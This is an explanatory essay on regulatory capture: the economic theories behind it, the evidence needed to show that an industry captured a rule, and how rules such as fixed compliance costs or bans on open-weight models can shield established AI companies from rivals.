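# Regulatory capture: how companies bend regulation to their interest, and how to tell it from sincere concern

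## What regulatory capture means

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the regulation it is subject to away from the public interest and towards its own. A business ethics encyclopedia hosted by Toronto Metropolitan University gives taxi licensing as an example. Cities officially regulate taxis to protect passengers, but critics sometimes allege that the rules mainly protect existing licence holders by making it hard for anyone else to start driving.

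Economists, political scientists and lawyers all use the term "regulatory capture", but not always with the same meaning. Some mean that companies obtain rules to keep competitors out. Others mean that companies persuade officials to relax rules or leave them unenforced. The definition affects both whether an accusation of capture is correct and what should be done about it.

### Public interest theory and its troubles

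From the late nineteenth century to the 1960s, most economists explained regulation with what is now called public interest theory, the view that regulation arises to correct market failures and serve the public. A market failure is a case where free exchange leaves people worse off than they need be, as when a single supplier can charge what it likes, or when a factory's smoke falls on people who never bought its goods. *Theories of Economic Regulation* (Posner, 1974) traced the theory to two assumptions, that markets are fragile and work badly if left alone, and that government regulation costs almost nothing. Anyone who accepts both can explain nearly every regulation as a response to a market failure.

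But if the theory is right, regulation should cluster in industries prone to monopoly and in those that impose large costs or benefits on outsiders. According to Posner, about fifteen years of research had found no such pattern. American governments heavily regulated trucking, taxis, airlines and stockbroking, where few economists saw any natural obstacle to competition.

The economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland studied electricity companies and found no evidence that regulation had lowered prices for consumers, according to ProMarket (2022), the publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. However, Sam Peltzman (1976) pointed out in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* that Stigler and Friedland's estimates showed no effect on rates in 1912 but a reduction of about 10 percent by 1937.

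Industries had often asked to be regulated, and Posner thought defenders of the theory could not explain this by saying that legislators meant well and agencies bungled the job. AT&T pressed for state regulation to end competition among telephone companies, and truckers and airlines supported controls on their own trades. He conceded that this did not settle the question, since other groups had backed the same laws. His deeper complaint was that nobody had explained how a public benefit turns into a statute. A policy that helps 51 percent of voters a little can pass even if it harms the other 49 percent a great deal.

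### Regulation as a market

Stigler's central thesis in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) was that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He explained this by treating regulation as a product that industries demand and politicians supply in return for votes and money.

Politicians can sell an industry the use of the state's power to coerce, which no private firm has. Stigler listed four things an industry might want from it. The most obvious is a cash subsidy. American airlines had collected $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies by 1968, some of it without carrying any mail. An industry may also want control over the entry of new firms. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not allowed one new trunk line since its creation in 1938. A third is control over substitutes and complements. Butter producers, for example,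 would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Finally, an industry may want the state to fix prices, because limiting the number of trucking firms does little for profits if each licensed firm can add more trucks and undercut the rest.

Cash is often the least attractive of the four, although it looks like the best. Stigler estimated that US oil import quotas cost $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, and reckoned that the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer it attracted, whereas the quotas came with control over who could enter.

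Arguments about capture often use the terms rent, barrier to entry and moat. A rent is profit above what a firm would earn under open competition. Rents attract newcomers, who compete them away unless there is a barrier to entry, meaning a cost or prohibition that falls more heavily on newcomers than on established firms. A cap on licences is an obvious barrier. Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, describe a less obvious one, the grandfather clause, which exempts existing firms from a new requirement and so raises later entrants' costs relative to theirs. A moat is business slang for any lasting advantage that keeps rivals out, and in regulatory capture the rule itself creates that advantage.

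Voters put up with this because of the collective action problem, which the economist Mancur Olson set out in 1965. A large group fails to act on a shared interest because each member's stake is small and each can free ride on the others' efforts. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million consumers $3 a year and brings ten firms $200 million a year between them. Consumers lose $300 million, so the country as a whole is $100 million poorer. Yet each firm gains $20 million, enough to pay for many lawyers and campaign donations, while an evening spent studying the bill is probably worth more to a consumer than the $3 she would save that year. She also has a reason to leave the work to others, since she would enjoy the lower price whether or not she helped to win it. The ten firms are tempted to free ride too, but there are so few of them that each contribution makes a visible difference.

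Elections only partly correct for this, because people vote rarely and on many issues at once. Stigler argued that a politician who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined enemies, and that she cannot keep her seat with only the mild approval of everyone who dislikes oil quotas, farm subsidies or unnecessary navy shipyards.

Stigler did not think industries get everything they ask for. Official procedures cause costly delays, powerful outsiders gain a say in decisions, and small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the original oil quotas, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily oil use and the largest only 3.8 percent. Even so, "as a rule" was a strong claim, given that the paper's own statistical tests gave mixed results. Carrigan and Coglianese add that events soon contradicted it in ways the 1971 version of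 the theory did not anticipate. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States removed much of the regulation that had protected airlines and truckers, and in the same era it adopted environmental and consumer rules that industry opposed.

### The political scientists and Peltzman's correction

The idea that an industry can control its regulator is older than Stigler's paper. In *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952), a study of the US railroad commission, Samuel Huntington argued that an agency stays healthy only while its political supporters outweigh its opponents. When the groups that demanded the agency lose interest or strength, it looks for support elsewhere, and the firms it regulates are a ready source. Marver Bernstein took a similarly bleak view of independent commissions in a 1955 book.

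In this version the agency begins with good intentions and is captured later. Posner considered it a hypothesis without a theory behind it. He objected that it doesn't explain why an industry strong enough to control an agency could not have blocked the agency's creation, or had one designed to suit it. Nor does it explain who wins when one agency oversees competitors, as the railroad commission did with railroads, truckers and barge lines. He also disliked the word "capture", because he thought the dealings between agencies and firms were more like bargaining than conquest. Stigler's account answers at least the first objection, since an industry can acquire favourable regulation from the start. Carrigan and Coglianese note that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in Stigler's 1971 article, although hardly anyone now discusses capture without citing it.

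Peltzman made the most important repair. He described Stigler's model as an auction in which the highest bidder wins the right to tax everybody else, and he began by writing that auction down. Let N be the number of voters and n the number who benefit from a regulation. The regulator wants the largest possible political majority M:

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

Here f is the net probability that a beneficiary supports the regulator, and h is the net probability that a loser opposes it. Enlarging the winning group adds potential supporters but spreads the gains more thinly, which lowers f. So far, the model's result matches Stigler's conclusion that the winners will usually be few.

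Peltzman then dropped the assumption that only one group can win. In his fuller model the regulator sets a price p. A higher price raises the industry's profit π, which earns support from producers, and it annoys consumers, which loses support. The best price for the regulator is the one at which these effects balance:

(support gained per dollar of profit) × (profit gained per dollar on the price) = (support lost per dollar on the price)

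A regulator who cares at all about consumers' votes will set the price below the one a cartel would choose. Profit peaks at the cartel's price, so a small cut would cost the industry almost nothing and would please consumers. For similar reasons, the regulator will not push the price all the way down to the competitive level, as long as profits bring some support. The price ends up between the two, and no single group gets everything. Some consumers may even benefit from subsidised prices while some producers pay. Peltzman expected the balance to favour producers in depressions and consumers in booms.

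This makes capture harder to detect. A rule that gives consumers some benefit may still reflect the industry's influence, and an industry may complain about a rule that has served it well.

### Definitions side by side

Later writers tried to define capture more precisely. Ernesto Dal Bó's review *Regulatory Capture* (2006) distinguishes a broad sense from a narrow one. In the broad sense, capture is any process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. In the narrow sense, as Maria Rosa Borges paraphrases it in *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, regulated firms influence and manipulate the authorities that are supposed to supervise them. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use a stricter definition, under which regulation must move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the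 intent and action of the industry itself".

| | Whose influence? | Over what? | Must the public lose? | Must the industry intend it? | Does weakening a rule count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stigler | An industry or occupation | Laws and the agencies that apply them | Expected, but not a condition | Generally, since the industry seeks the rule | Hardly; the theory concerns rules that an industry acquires |
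| Dal Bó, broad sense | Any special interest | State action of any kind | No | No | Yes |
| Dal Bó, narrow sense | Regulated firms | The agencies that supervise them | Not stated | Implied by "manipulate" | Yes |
| Carpenter and Moss | The regulated industry | The law and its application | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In Dal Bó's broad sense, almost any law with a lobby behind it counts as captured, so calling a law captured is not much of an accusation. Carpenter and Moss's definition keeps the accusation meaningful by requiring the accuser to say what the public interest was, specifically enough that a critic could prove the account wrong. It also requires intent, because a rule can benefit an industry by accident, by mistake or as a side effect of serving the public.

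Philip Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls their standard exceptionally demanding. He notes that even the Civil Aeronautics Board, their nearest thing to a proven case, does not fully meet it. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real capture because they believe that false diagnoses are currently far more common. Their standard seems right for judging a particular company, because a charge of capture is an allegation about what the company did and why, and evidence that it made money establishes neither.

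### Lobbying, corruption and failure

Capture is one possible result of lobbying. A company can also lobby and lose, or lobby for a rule that helps both itself and the public. Carrigan and Coglianese complain that Stigler gave little attention to that last possibility.

Capture does not require bribery. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a paper on AI policy, lists other routes: industry's superior expertise, the movement of staff between agencies and firms, and the power to set the agenda. Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook, which scholars call cultural capture. In some corruption, officials take the initiative. Borges describes "toll" theories, in which officials create burdensome rules so they can collect payments from the firms that must follow them.

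An agency can also be corrupt when it is doubtful that it was captured. Wallach recounts a study by Carrigan of the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Some of its staff took bribes and lavish gifts from the firms they regulated. Critics blamed capture for the agency's policy of giving priority to energy production, but that policy had broad public support.

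Regulation can also fail without capture. Posner observed that legislatures had told agencies to hold prices down to firms' costs when the tools for measuring those costs probably did not exist. An agency given that task will fail however independent it is. Voters can also choose lenient regulation. In a study of mine safety that Wallach summarises, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that apparent capture could be the work of an elected government that favoured business.

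### Strong, weak and corrosive capture

Carpenter and Moss argue that capture comes in degrees, and the degree affects the remedy. Suppose a rule would bring the public a net benefit of $100 million a year without industry influence. If industry influence cuts the benefit to $60 million, the capture is weak, because the public gets less than it should but is still better off than with no rule. Repeal would lose that $60 million, so it makes more sense to fix the rule. If influence turns the benefit into a loss of $40 million, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one.

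The degree of capture depends on how the public fares. An agency devoted to its industry still counts as weakly captured if its rules do some good on balance. The line is not perfectly sharp, since a rule can do a little good and yet be so ineffective that only replacing it entirely would solve the problem.

In corrosive capture, an industry weakens or blocks rules, or weakens their enforcement, and profits from lower costs instead of from the absence of rivals. Carpenter and Moss cite, as plausible examples, rulings by two federal banking regulators in the 1990s and early 2000s that stopped states from applying their own mortgage laws to federally chartered lenders. They also mention banks that arrange their legal form to fall under the least rigorous regulator.

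The direction of capture matters most when the capture is strong. If a rule mainly shuts out competitors, repeal may well be the solution. Wallach credits the deregulation of the 1970s and after, which capture theory helped inspire, with making trucking cheaper and opening air travel to ordinary people. But if an industry has severely weakened a safety rule, repeal would remove the constraints that remain. The solution then is a replacement strong enough to do what the old rule was meant to do.

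Wallach is suspicious of extending "capture" to include failures to regulate. He says earlier capture theorists would not have recognised such failures as capture, and he suspects that the new meaning serves people who want more regulation, much as the old one served people who wanted less. He may be right about the politics. But companies that gut a rule for their own profit at the public's expense are doing the same kind of thing as companies that obtain a rule for that purpose, so it would be odd to apply the term to only one of them.

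In everyday usage, "capture" tends to have one meaning at a time. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Deepwater Horizon spill, people who complained of capture mostly meant lax oversight. In arguments about AI, the word usually means that large companies ask for rules that smaller ones cannot afford to meet. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats capture and rent-seeking as the same thing and refers to "regulatory moats", though it adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for them in recent decades. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists the entrenchment of established firms among the dangers of writing new laws for new technologies. The broader sense is still sometimes used. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as risks of AI, defines capture as the process that directs regulation away from the public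 interest and towards the interests of specific groups. Under that definition, an AI company could be accused of capture for lobbying to defeat a sound safety bill as well as for drafting a bill to hamper its rivals.

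## What a claim of capture has to show

Whether a company stands accused of weakening a rule or of obtaining one, its accuser has to prove the same things. Carpenter and Moss divide their definition of capture into three requirements:

1. A defeasible model of the public interest, meaning one that a critic could show to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that public interest and towards the industry's interest.
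3. Intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

In an invented case, a state orders every cheese-maker to install a $200,000 system that monitors milk for bacteria. The largest producers lobbied for the order, and small dairies say it will ruin them. A newspaper calls this regulatory capture. So far, the newspaper has shown that some companies wanted a rule and got it.

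### Stating the public interest

The newspaper first has to say which rule would have served the public better. It might argue that the state should choose the cheapest method that keeps contaminated cheese out of shops, and that a $5,000 test kit does this as well as the monitoring system. The producers could weaken that argument, and with it the charge of capture, by showing that the kit misses one contaminated batch in ten. The statement that food regulation should "put people before profits" can't support a charge of capture, because nobody could refute it.

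Carpenter and Moss do not say where the model should come from. Some people would base it on what citizens and their representatives have repeatedly voted for, while others would weigh costs and benefits across society. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a practical substitute: the purpose of statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works well for charges against an agency, because courts already compare agencies' decisions with the law. It is much less useful if the industry shaped the statute itself, as Stigler believed truckers' rivals and licensed occupations had done.

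The legal scholar David Freeman Engstrom, in *Corralling Capture*, objects that people can present virtually any policy as serving the public. The accuser therefore has good reason to test the defenders' model as well as her own. If the cheese rule makes sense on the producers' estimate of the danger but not on the newspaper's, the two sides need to settle how dangerous the cheese is before they can tell whether there was capture.

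Carpenter points out that a policy whose costs exceed its benefits may be unwise, but that this inefficiency alone does not amount to capture.

### Showing that policy moved

Evidence of a shift can come from earlier drafts, staff recommendations, or the agency's past practice. In the cheese case, the newspaper would have strong evidence if the agency's scientists had proposed the test kit and the final rule replaced it with the monitoring system.

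Anyone who claims capture needs to compare the final rule with their model of the public interest, as well as with the first draft. In The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, Cary Coglianese imagines an industry that persuades a regulator to weaken a planned standard, so that it costs firms billions of dollars instead of tens of billions. The firms are better off than if they had not lobbied, but worse off than with no regulation. If the original standard would have cost far more than it was worth, the lobbying moved the policy towards the public interest, which a comparison with the first draft alone would not show.

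Carpenter and Moss's definition requires policy to move "consistently or repeatedly" toward an industry's interests, but Coglianese notes that there is no accepted way to count such shifts. One weakened rule or one skipped inspection seems too little to show that a whole agency is captured, but a single licensing statute can keep newcomers out for decades.

Some shifts are also much easier to see than others. American agencies generally have to publish proposed rules and invite comments, which leaves a record. Engstrom argues that capture is a greater worry in smaller decisions, such as whether to bring an enforcement case, because they leave less of a record. His example is the US Justice Department's decisions on whether to join fraud lawsuits that private citizens bring on the government's behalf. Even Congress had no overall picture of those decisions until he assembled the first large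 dataset. Engstrom finds little solid evidence for capture in its classic form but allows that researchers may have been looking in the wrong place. A clean rulemaking record is therefore weak evidence that an agency enforces its rules fairly.

If regulation has not shifted toward an industry's interest, the industry may have tried to capture its regulator and failed, or may never have needed to try. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to repeal the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that the commission would grow more inclined to the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter shows only what one interested observer expected. To show that he was right,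 one would have to look at what the commission did.

### Showing that the industry caused it

An accuser can usually find out whether an industry lobbied, but it is harder to tell whether the lobbying changed anything, because that depends on what officials would have done without it. Useful evidence includes a lobbyist's draft that reappears in the final text, or an official's account of why the agency changed course. Internal company documents can show what the firms hoped to gain. If a large cheese producer wrote in a memo that the kit worked as well as the monitoring system, but that the system would put the small dairies out of business, that would be strong evidence of intent.

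A correlation between donations and friendly decisions is usually ambiguous, because companies may give to politicians who already agree with them. Researchers can sometimes get closer to cause and effect with a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes an industry's opportunities for influence. *Power Play*, a study of American electric utilities, uses the 2005 repeal of a federal law on utility holding companies. The law was mainly meant to curb the utilities' monopoly power, but it also barred them from contributing to campaigns. Its repeal legalised direct contributions in 30 states. Because the change was made in federal law, it is less likely to reflect what any one state's regulators already thought.

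Carpenter and Moss ask accusers to show a plausible cause of an appreciable part of the shift. They do not require a natural experiment, which most accusers won't have. Even a plausible cause is hard to show, and it is the part of the standard that the case against the Civil Aeronautics Board does not fully meet.

Without evidence of intent and action, innocent explanations such as accident remain possible. Coglianese adds laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence, which can all lead to policies that favour some interests over others. The criticism that a rule harmed the public and helped the industry may still be true and serious, but it does not establish capture.

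### Inferring purpose from effect

The most common mistake is to infer intent from who gained, without separate evidence of it. Stigler recommended this approach in a 1975 note, quoted by Carpenter and Moss, where he wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects."

The economist Roger Noll explained in 1989 why it is dangerous to infer capture from the fact that a regulation has winners. Every regulation redistributes income, so it has winners, and some organisation probably represents them. A researcher who looks for winners is almost certain to find some, and if that counts as confirmation, no regulation could ever count against the theory of capture.

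Carpenter and Moss give an example from the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who wrote in 1992 about American limits on cotton dust in factories. Large firms had stopped asking for changes to the standard once they complied with it, and Viscusi presumed that they now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but rules also survive because American institutions make policy hard to change, or because the public likes them. The firms' silence is consistent with all three explanations.

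Stigler's own statistical tests had a similar problem. One concerned the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to compete with railroads for freight between cities. He expected states to allow heavier trucks where many farmers used them, because farmers were politically powerful. He also expected higher limits where the average railroad haul was long, because trucks mainly threatened the railroads over short distances. Finally, he thought the public would object less to heavy trucks where the roads were good. He estimated an equation of this form, once for four-wheel trucks and once for six-wheel trucks:

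weight limit = a + b × (trucks per 1,000 farm population) + c × (average rail haul) + d × (share of highways with a high-grade surface)

All three factors were statistically significant and worked in the direction he predicted.

However, Carrigan and Coglianese, drawing on Carpenter's work, offer an explanation without railroad influence. Sparsely populated states have longer rail hauls because goods must travel further to reach people. They can also allow heavier trucks at less risk because fewer people are endangered. Legislators who cared only about safety might therefore have produced the same correlation between long hauls and high weight limits.

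Stigler had better evidence from Texas and Louisiana. Those states let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railroad station, but limited trucks that served two or more, and so competed with the railroad, to 7,000 pounds. Population density does not easily explain this difference, and it is hard to think of a safety reason for it, but it closely matches the railroads' interest.

The other test concerned occupational licensing. For each of several occupations, Stigler compared the year in which each state first regulated entry with the occupation's share of the state's workforce and the fraction of its members who lived in large cities. He expected large and urban occupations to win licensing earlier, because larger occupations have more votes and members who live close together can organise more easily. Nine of his estimates were statistically significant, all in the predicted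 direction. But more than half were not significant, and many of those were in the opposite direction. When he pooled the occupations, city living had a clear effect, with an entirely urban occupation predicted to win licensing about twelve years before an entirely non-urban one. The effect of size was indistinguishable from zero, with a t-statistic of 0.59, where researchers usually look for about 2. Stigler called the results "not robust".

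Carrigan and Coglianese again point out a public-interest explanation. Licensing can protect customers who can't judge the quality of a service. A legislature that wanted to protect them might start where the most people bought and sold the service, often where the occupation was large and urban.

The figures for veterinarians fit Stigler's account better. States with many livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later than other states. Stigler's theory predicts this delay, because livestock farmers were an identifiable group of customers with a reason to resist higher fees. If need drove licensing, we would expect those states to have acted earlier. But evidence from one occupation is not enough to establish the whole theory.

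Given these rival explanations, Stigler's correlations for trucks and barbers would probably look much the same whether or not he was right. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, makes the same complaint about several generations of research. Few studies that find a correlation between policy and an industry's wishes can rule out that the industry and the public wanted the same thing.

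### How an uncaptured regulator can favour large firms

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) examines whether a pattern of favours to large, established firms is evidence of capture. Carpenter built a mathematical model to see whether such firms would still come out ahead if they had no more political influence than other firms and their products were no better. The model applies to many kinds of licensing, but he based it on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new drugs before companies can sell them.

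The regulator in the model wants to keep its reputation for protecting patients. Approving a dangerous drug would damage that reputation, and a later recall would not repair it, so the regulator treats approval as irreversible. But patients who need the drug put pressure on the agency if it delays. The regulator watches the clinical trials and has to decide when it has seen enough evidence.

Each drug has a true level of danger μ, which the regulator does not know. The harm it observes after trials of length t is

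X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where z(t) is random noise and σ measures how noisy the trials are. Before the trials, the regulator knows only the average danger of new drugs and the variance s around that average. After trials of length t, its remaining uncertainty about the drug is

S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

which falls as the trials go on. The regulator approves the drug once

estimated danger ≤ δA − (an allowance for remaining uncertainty)

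Here A is the political benefit of approval, and δ is the rate at which the regulator discounts the future. The allowance reflects the value of waiting, because another month of trials might reveal a danger that the regulator could not undo after approval. As S(t) falls, the allowance shrinks and approval becomes easier, even though Carpenter assumes that the regulator is risk-neutral, meaning that it doesn't dislike uncertainty in itself.

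Firms differ in how carefully they make drugs, so the regulator also has to learn about each firm. Carpenter gives this firm-specific danger a variance of 1 at the start. For a firm with nine approved drugs and none pending, his formula reduces the variance to 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If s and σ² both equal 1, the regulator starts with a total variance of 2 for a newcomer's drug and 1.1 for the experienced firm's. It needs about 0.4 units of trial time to become as certain about the newcomer's drug as it was about the experienced firm's at the start. The newcomer can therefore expect to wait longer, even if the two firms are equally careful. Larger firms submit more drugs, so they benefit most from familiarity. Up to a point, familiarity can outweigh a worse-than-average safety record.

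Carpenter finds a further advantage for whoever enters a market first. He assumes that patients stop pressing for new drugs once they have one that works. Suppose a disease has 100,000 sufferers and the first drug cures half of them. Approving it helps 50,000 people who had no treatment. A second drug that cures 60 percent is better, but only 50,000 people are still waiting, so it helps 30,000 of them. Leaving aside drugs still in development, the regulator has less reason to hurry the second approval. The advantage disappears if the improvement is large enough, as when the first drug cures 10 percent of patients and the regulator expects the next to cure 90 percent. Large firms often reach new markets first, so on average they benefit more from this advantage.

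The delay itself also does more damage to small firms, because a company with one product is more likely to run out of money during a long review than a company with twenty.

The regulator in the model responds only to its reputation and to patients, but large old firms still get faster approvals, and someone who followed Stigler's advice would conclude from this that they had captured the agency. The model does not show that the real FDA is free of industry influence, and Carpenter notes that capture and familiarity could reinforce each other. The model also takes the supply of applications as given, although real firms choose what to submit partly by guessing what the regulator will accept.

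Carpenter's model offers ways to tell the two explanations apart. If familiarity is the cause, the advantage of size should shrink, and perhaps vanish, when researchers compare firms with the same number of past applications. A firm's safety reputation should affect how quickly it gets approval. The advantage of entering first should depend on how well patients are organised, whereas a capture theorist would look at how well producers are organised. Carpenter cites work by Mary Olson, who found that among drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, firms with more employees and more applications got faster decisions. The effect of applications fits his model well, but the effect of employees is harder to interpret because capture theory also predicts that bigger firms will do better.

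### Does requiring intent let companies off?

Companies seldom write down that they mean to harm the public, so a standard that requires intent may catch careless companies but miss discreet ones. Carpenter and Moss make the standard even harder to meet by requiring that the industry push policy away from the public interest "actively and knowingly". Read literally, this excludes executives who have persuaded themselves that a rule that suits their company is good for everyone, even if the public loses just as much. Cultural capture is especially difficult to prove, because officials may not realise that they have adopted the industry's outlook, yet Carpenter and Moss still want evidence that firms deliberately tried to change how officials think for private benefit.

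Carpenter and Moss accept this drawback because they think false accusations are the more common error, and their book includes case studies in which earlier writers diagnosed capture too readily. They also argue that false accusations do harm, because people who allege capture often go on to demand that the rule or agency be abolished instead of repaired. But nobody has counted both kinds of error, so their view of which is more common is a judgement.

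How much evidence a claim of capture needs should depend on how the claim will be used. A legislature that wants to give consumers a stronger voice at an agency can reasonably act on suspicion, because the precaution does little harm and accuses nobody. Anyone who accuses a particular company of capturing its regulator should have evidence of what the company was trying to do. Presuming capture whenever an agency keeps adopting the industry's proposals would catch more of the companies that hide their motives, but it would also condemn agencies whose industries had proposed good rules. A company's conduct can reveal its intent without a confession, as when it opposes an equally safe alternative that would be easier on its rivals.

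### Who makes the accusation

Those most likely to allege capture often took part in the dispute themselves. In *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) studied 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents, asking interest groups that had taken part in developing them whether they would describe the process as captured. She gave all the groups the same definition so that they would not disagree merely because they meant different things by the word.

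They still disagreed, even about the same rulemaking. Groups that got less of what they wanted were more likely to call the process captured. Yackee suggests that some groups may use the accusation to discredit rules they dislike.

Groups that lost may have been right to complain, since if an industry really had captured a rulemaking, the groups on the other side would have lost. The correlation alone cannot distinguish these groups from sore losers. But groups disagreed about the same process under the same definition, so some of them must have been wrong, and losing seems to have influenced their answers. Accusations of capture from the losing side are therefore weak evidence, as are winners' assurances that the process was fair.

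### A checklist for any charge of capture

1. **Which decision, and which companies?** Name the statute, clause or enforcement decision. If firms in the industry disagreed, say which of them wanted it.
2. **What should the policy have been?** Say what evidence would prove this account wrong, and test the best account that the rule's defenders can give.
3. **How far is the policy from that, and who gains from the difference?** Compare it with having no rule as well, since that separates weak capture from strong.
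4. **What would officials have done without the industry?** Look at earlier drafts, past practice, and places where the industry was weaker or stayed out.
5. **What did the companies do, and what were they trying to achieve?** Lobbying records can establish the action. Intent needs documents, testimony or revealing conduct.
6. **What else could explain the result?** Consider public support, inertia, error, greater need for the rule, and a regulator's familiarity with established firms.
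7. **What does the accuser stand to gain?** Ask whether she would have called the same process captured if she had won.
8. **What remains unproven?** If the companies acted but policy did not move, call it attempted capture at most. If policy moved in their favour but nothing shows that they caused it, call it a windfall. If they caused a harmful change but their intent is unclear, say that they had a harmful influence, and leave the charge of capture open.

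## Who gains from a rule: regulation as a moat

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Anyone who suspects a company of capture should therefore work out whether it would profit from the rule it asked for. Profit alone would not show what the company intended. But if the company would lose money, the accuser needs to explain what else it stood to gain.

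### A worked example

Many rules impose fixed costs, which do not grow with a company's sales. A company has to write the same safety documents and hire much the same lawyers whether it has a thousand customers or a million. Suppose a new rule costs every company that develops AI models $30 million a year. That is 0.3 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 60 percent for one that takes in $50 million. If the smaller company made a profit of $25 million a year before the rule, it now loses $5 million a year, and will probably close or sell itself to a larger company.

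The large company keeps the customers that such rivals would have won from it. Its net gain is

(sales the excluded rivals would have taken from it × profit margin on those sales) − its own compliance cost

If the rivals would have taken 2 percent of the company's sales, the rule protects $200 million of revenue. At a 50 percent margin, that is worth $100 million, so the company is $70 million better off after paying for compliance. It would break even if the rule protected only 0.6 percent of its sales.

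The 2 percent is the hardest number to defend, because small companies may mostly take customers from one another or serve customers the large company never wanted. Anyone making the accusation should be able to name the excluded rivals and say which companies they would have taken customers from.

If the legislature instead exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less, the small rivals pay nothing and stay in business. The large company still pays its $30 million but no longer gains the $100 million, so it loses $30 million overall.

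The exemption does not help a follower, a mid-sized company trying to catch up with the leaders. A follower with revenue of $600 million pays 5 percent of it to comply, about 17 times the large company's share. The exemption's cutoff also gives companies just below it a reason not to grow. At the same 50 percent margin, a company with revenue of $500 million earns $250 million. Once it crosses the cutoff, it owes $30 million and needs revenue of $560 million to earn $250 million again. If the rule weakens followers enough that the large company keeps $60 million in sales it would have lost to them, the large company recovers its $30 million. Legislators can shrink this effect by phasing duties in.

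A company can also gain without a moat by lobbying for a weaker standard, as the firms in Coglianese's example did. If the legislature would otherwise have passed a rule with the same exemption that cost the large company $80 million a year, the $30 million version saves it $50 million a year.

### Raising rivals' costs

Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs, because a company gains from a measure that costs its competitors more than it costs the company. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares it with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rivals give up. Predatory pricing costs the predator money now in return for uncertain profits later, and a large predator loses money faster than its smaller victim. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if no rival leaves the market, because a rival with higher costs produces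 less. The paper gives the example of a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

Their model has one dominant company and many small rivals. Customers buy a total quantity D(p) at price p, and the rivals together supply S(p, a), where a measures how far the dominant company pursues the strategy, for instance how strict a standard it obtains. The dominant company sells what is left:

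x = D(p) − S(p, a)

Economists call this its residual demand. It chooses its output and the strategy to maximise p × x − C(x, a), where C is its total cost. A sufficient condition for the strategy to pay is that, at the company's original output,

rise in the price it can charge > rise in its own average cost

How far the price rises depends on how easily customers and rivals respond. For a small change, the equation for residual demand implies that

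rise in price = (rise in rivals' marginal cost) / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

Here marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, σ is the dominant company's market share, and ε and εₛ measure how strongly customers' demand and rivals' supply respond to price. Suppose the dominant company has 60 percent of the market, εₛ is 2, and a standard raises costs by $10 a unit for rivals and $3 a unit for the dominant company. If customers have few alternatives and ε is 0.5, the price rises by about $6.15 and the dominant company gains about $3.15 a unit. If customers can easily do without the product and ε is 2, the price rises by only about $2.86 and the dominant company loses about 14 cents a unit.

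The $30 million in the earlier example works differently because it is a fixed cost. It does not raise the cost of each additional sale, so a rival that survives has no new reason to raise its price or sell less. A fixed cost helps the large company mainly by making rivals close, stay out or invest less. Anyone who claims that a fixed cost created a moat should therefore look for rivals that closed or never entered. If the rule instead raises the cost of each unit, the evidence should show up in prices.

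Salop and Scheffman also found that a rule can raise profits across a whole industry. If barriers already keep newcomers out, a rule that raises every company's costs equally can increase the price by more than it increases average cost. This can happen when marginal costs rise more than average costs and customers are not very sensitive to price. Small companies may then support the rule even though it raises their costs.

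Customers usually lose from the higher price, but if the rule also makes the product better, they may value the improvement enough to be better off overall. A safety rule can therefore both protect the public and build a moat.

### Which rules make the deepest moats

Some possible AI rules would protect established companies far more than others would. The comparison below assumes a large company with closed models, which customers can use only through its service or its partners'. Some of its rivals publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The last column is a judgement about typical versions of each rule.

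| Rule | Cost to the large company | Cost to its rivals | Likely moat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence, with a cap on numbers or wide official discretion | Application and compliance | Some cannot enter at any price | Large |
| Licence for anyone who meets a fixed standard | Application and compliance | Similar costs, spread over fewer sales | Depends on the cost of the standard |
| Liability for harm | Damages and insurance; its wealth attracts lawsuits | Insurance, and damages up to what the company owns | Small, sometimes negative |
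| Transparency duties | Staff time and some lost secrecy | Similar staff time, spread over fewer sales | Small |
| Testing before release | New models earn money later, while old ones keep selling | Newcomers wait for their first income | Large against newcomers; negative if only the leaders must wait |
| Ban on open-weight models | Little or nothing | Open-weight developers lose their business | Large |

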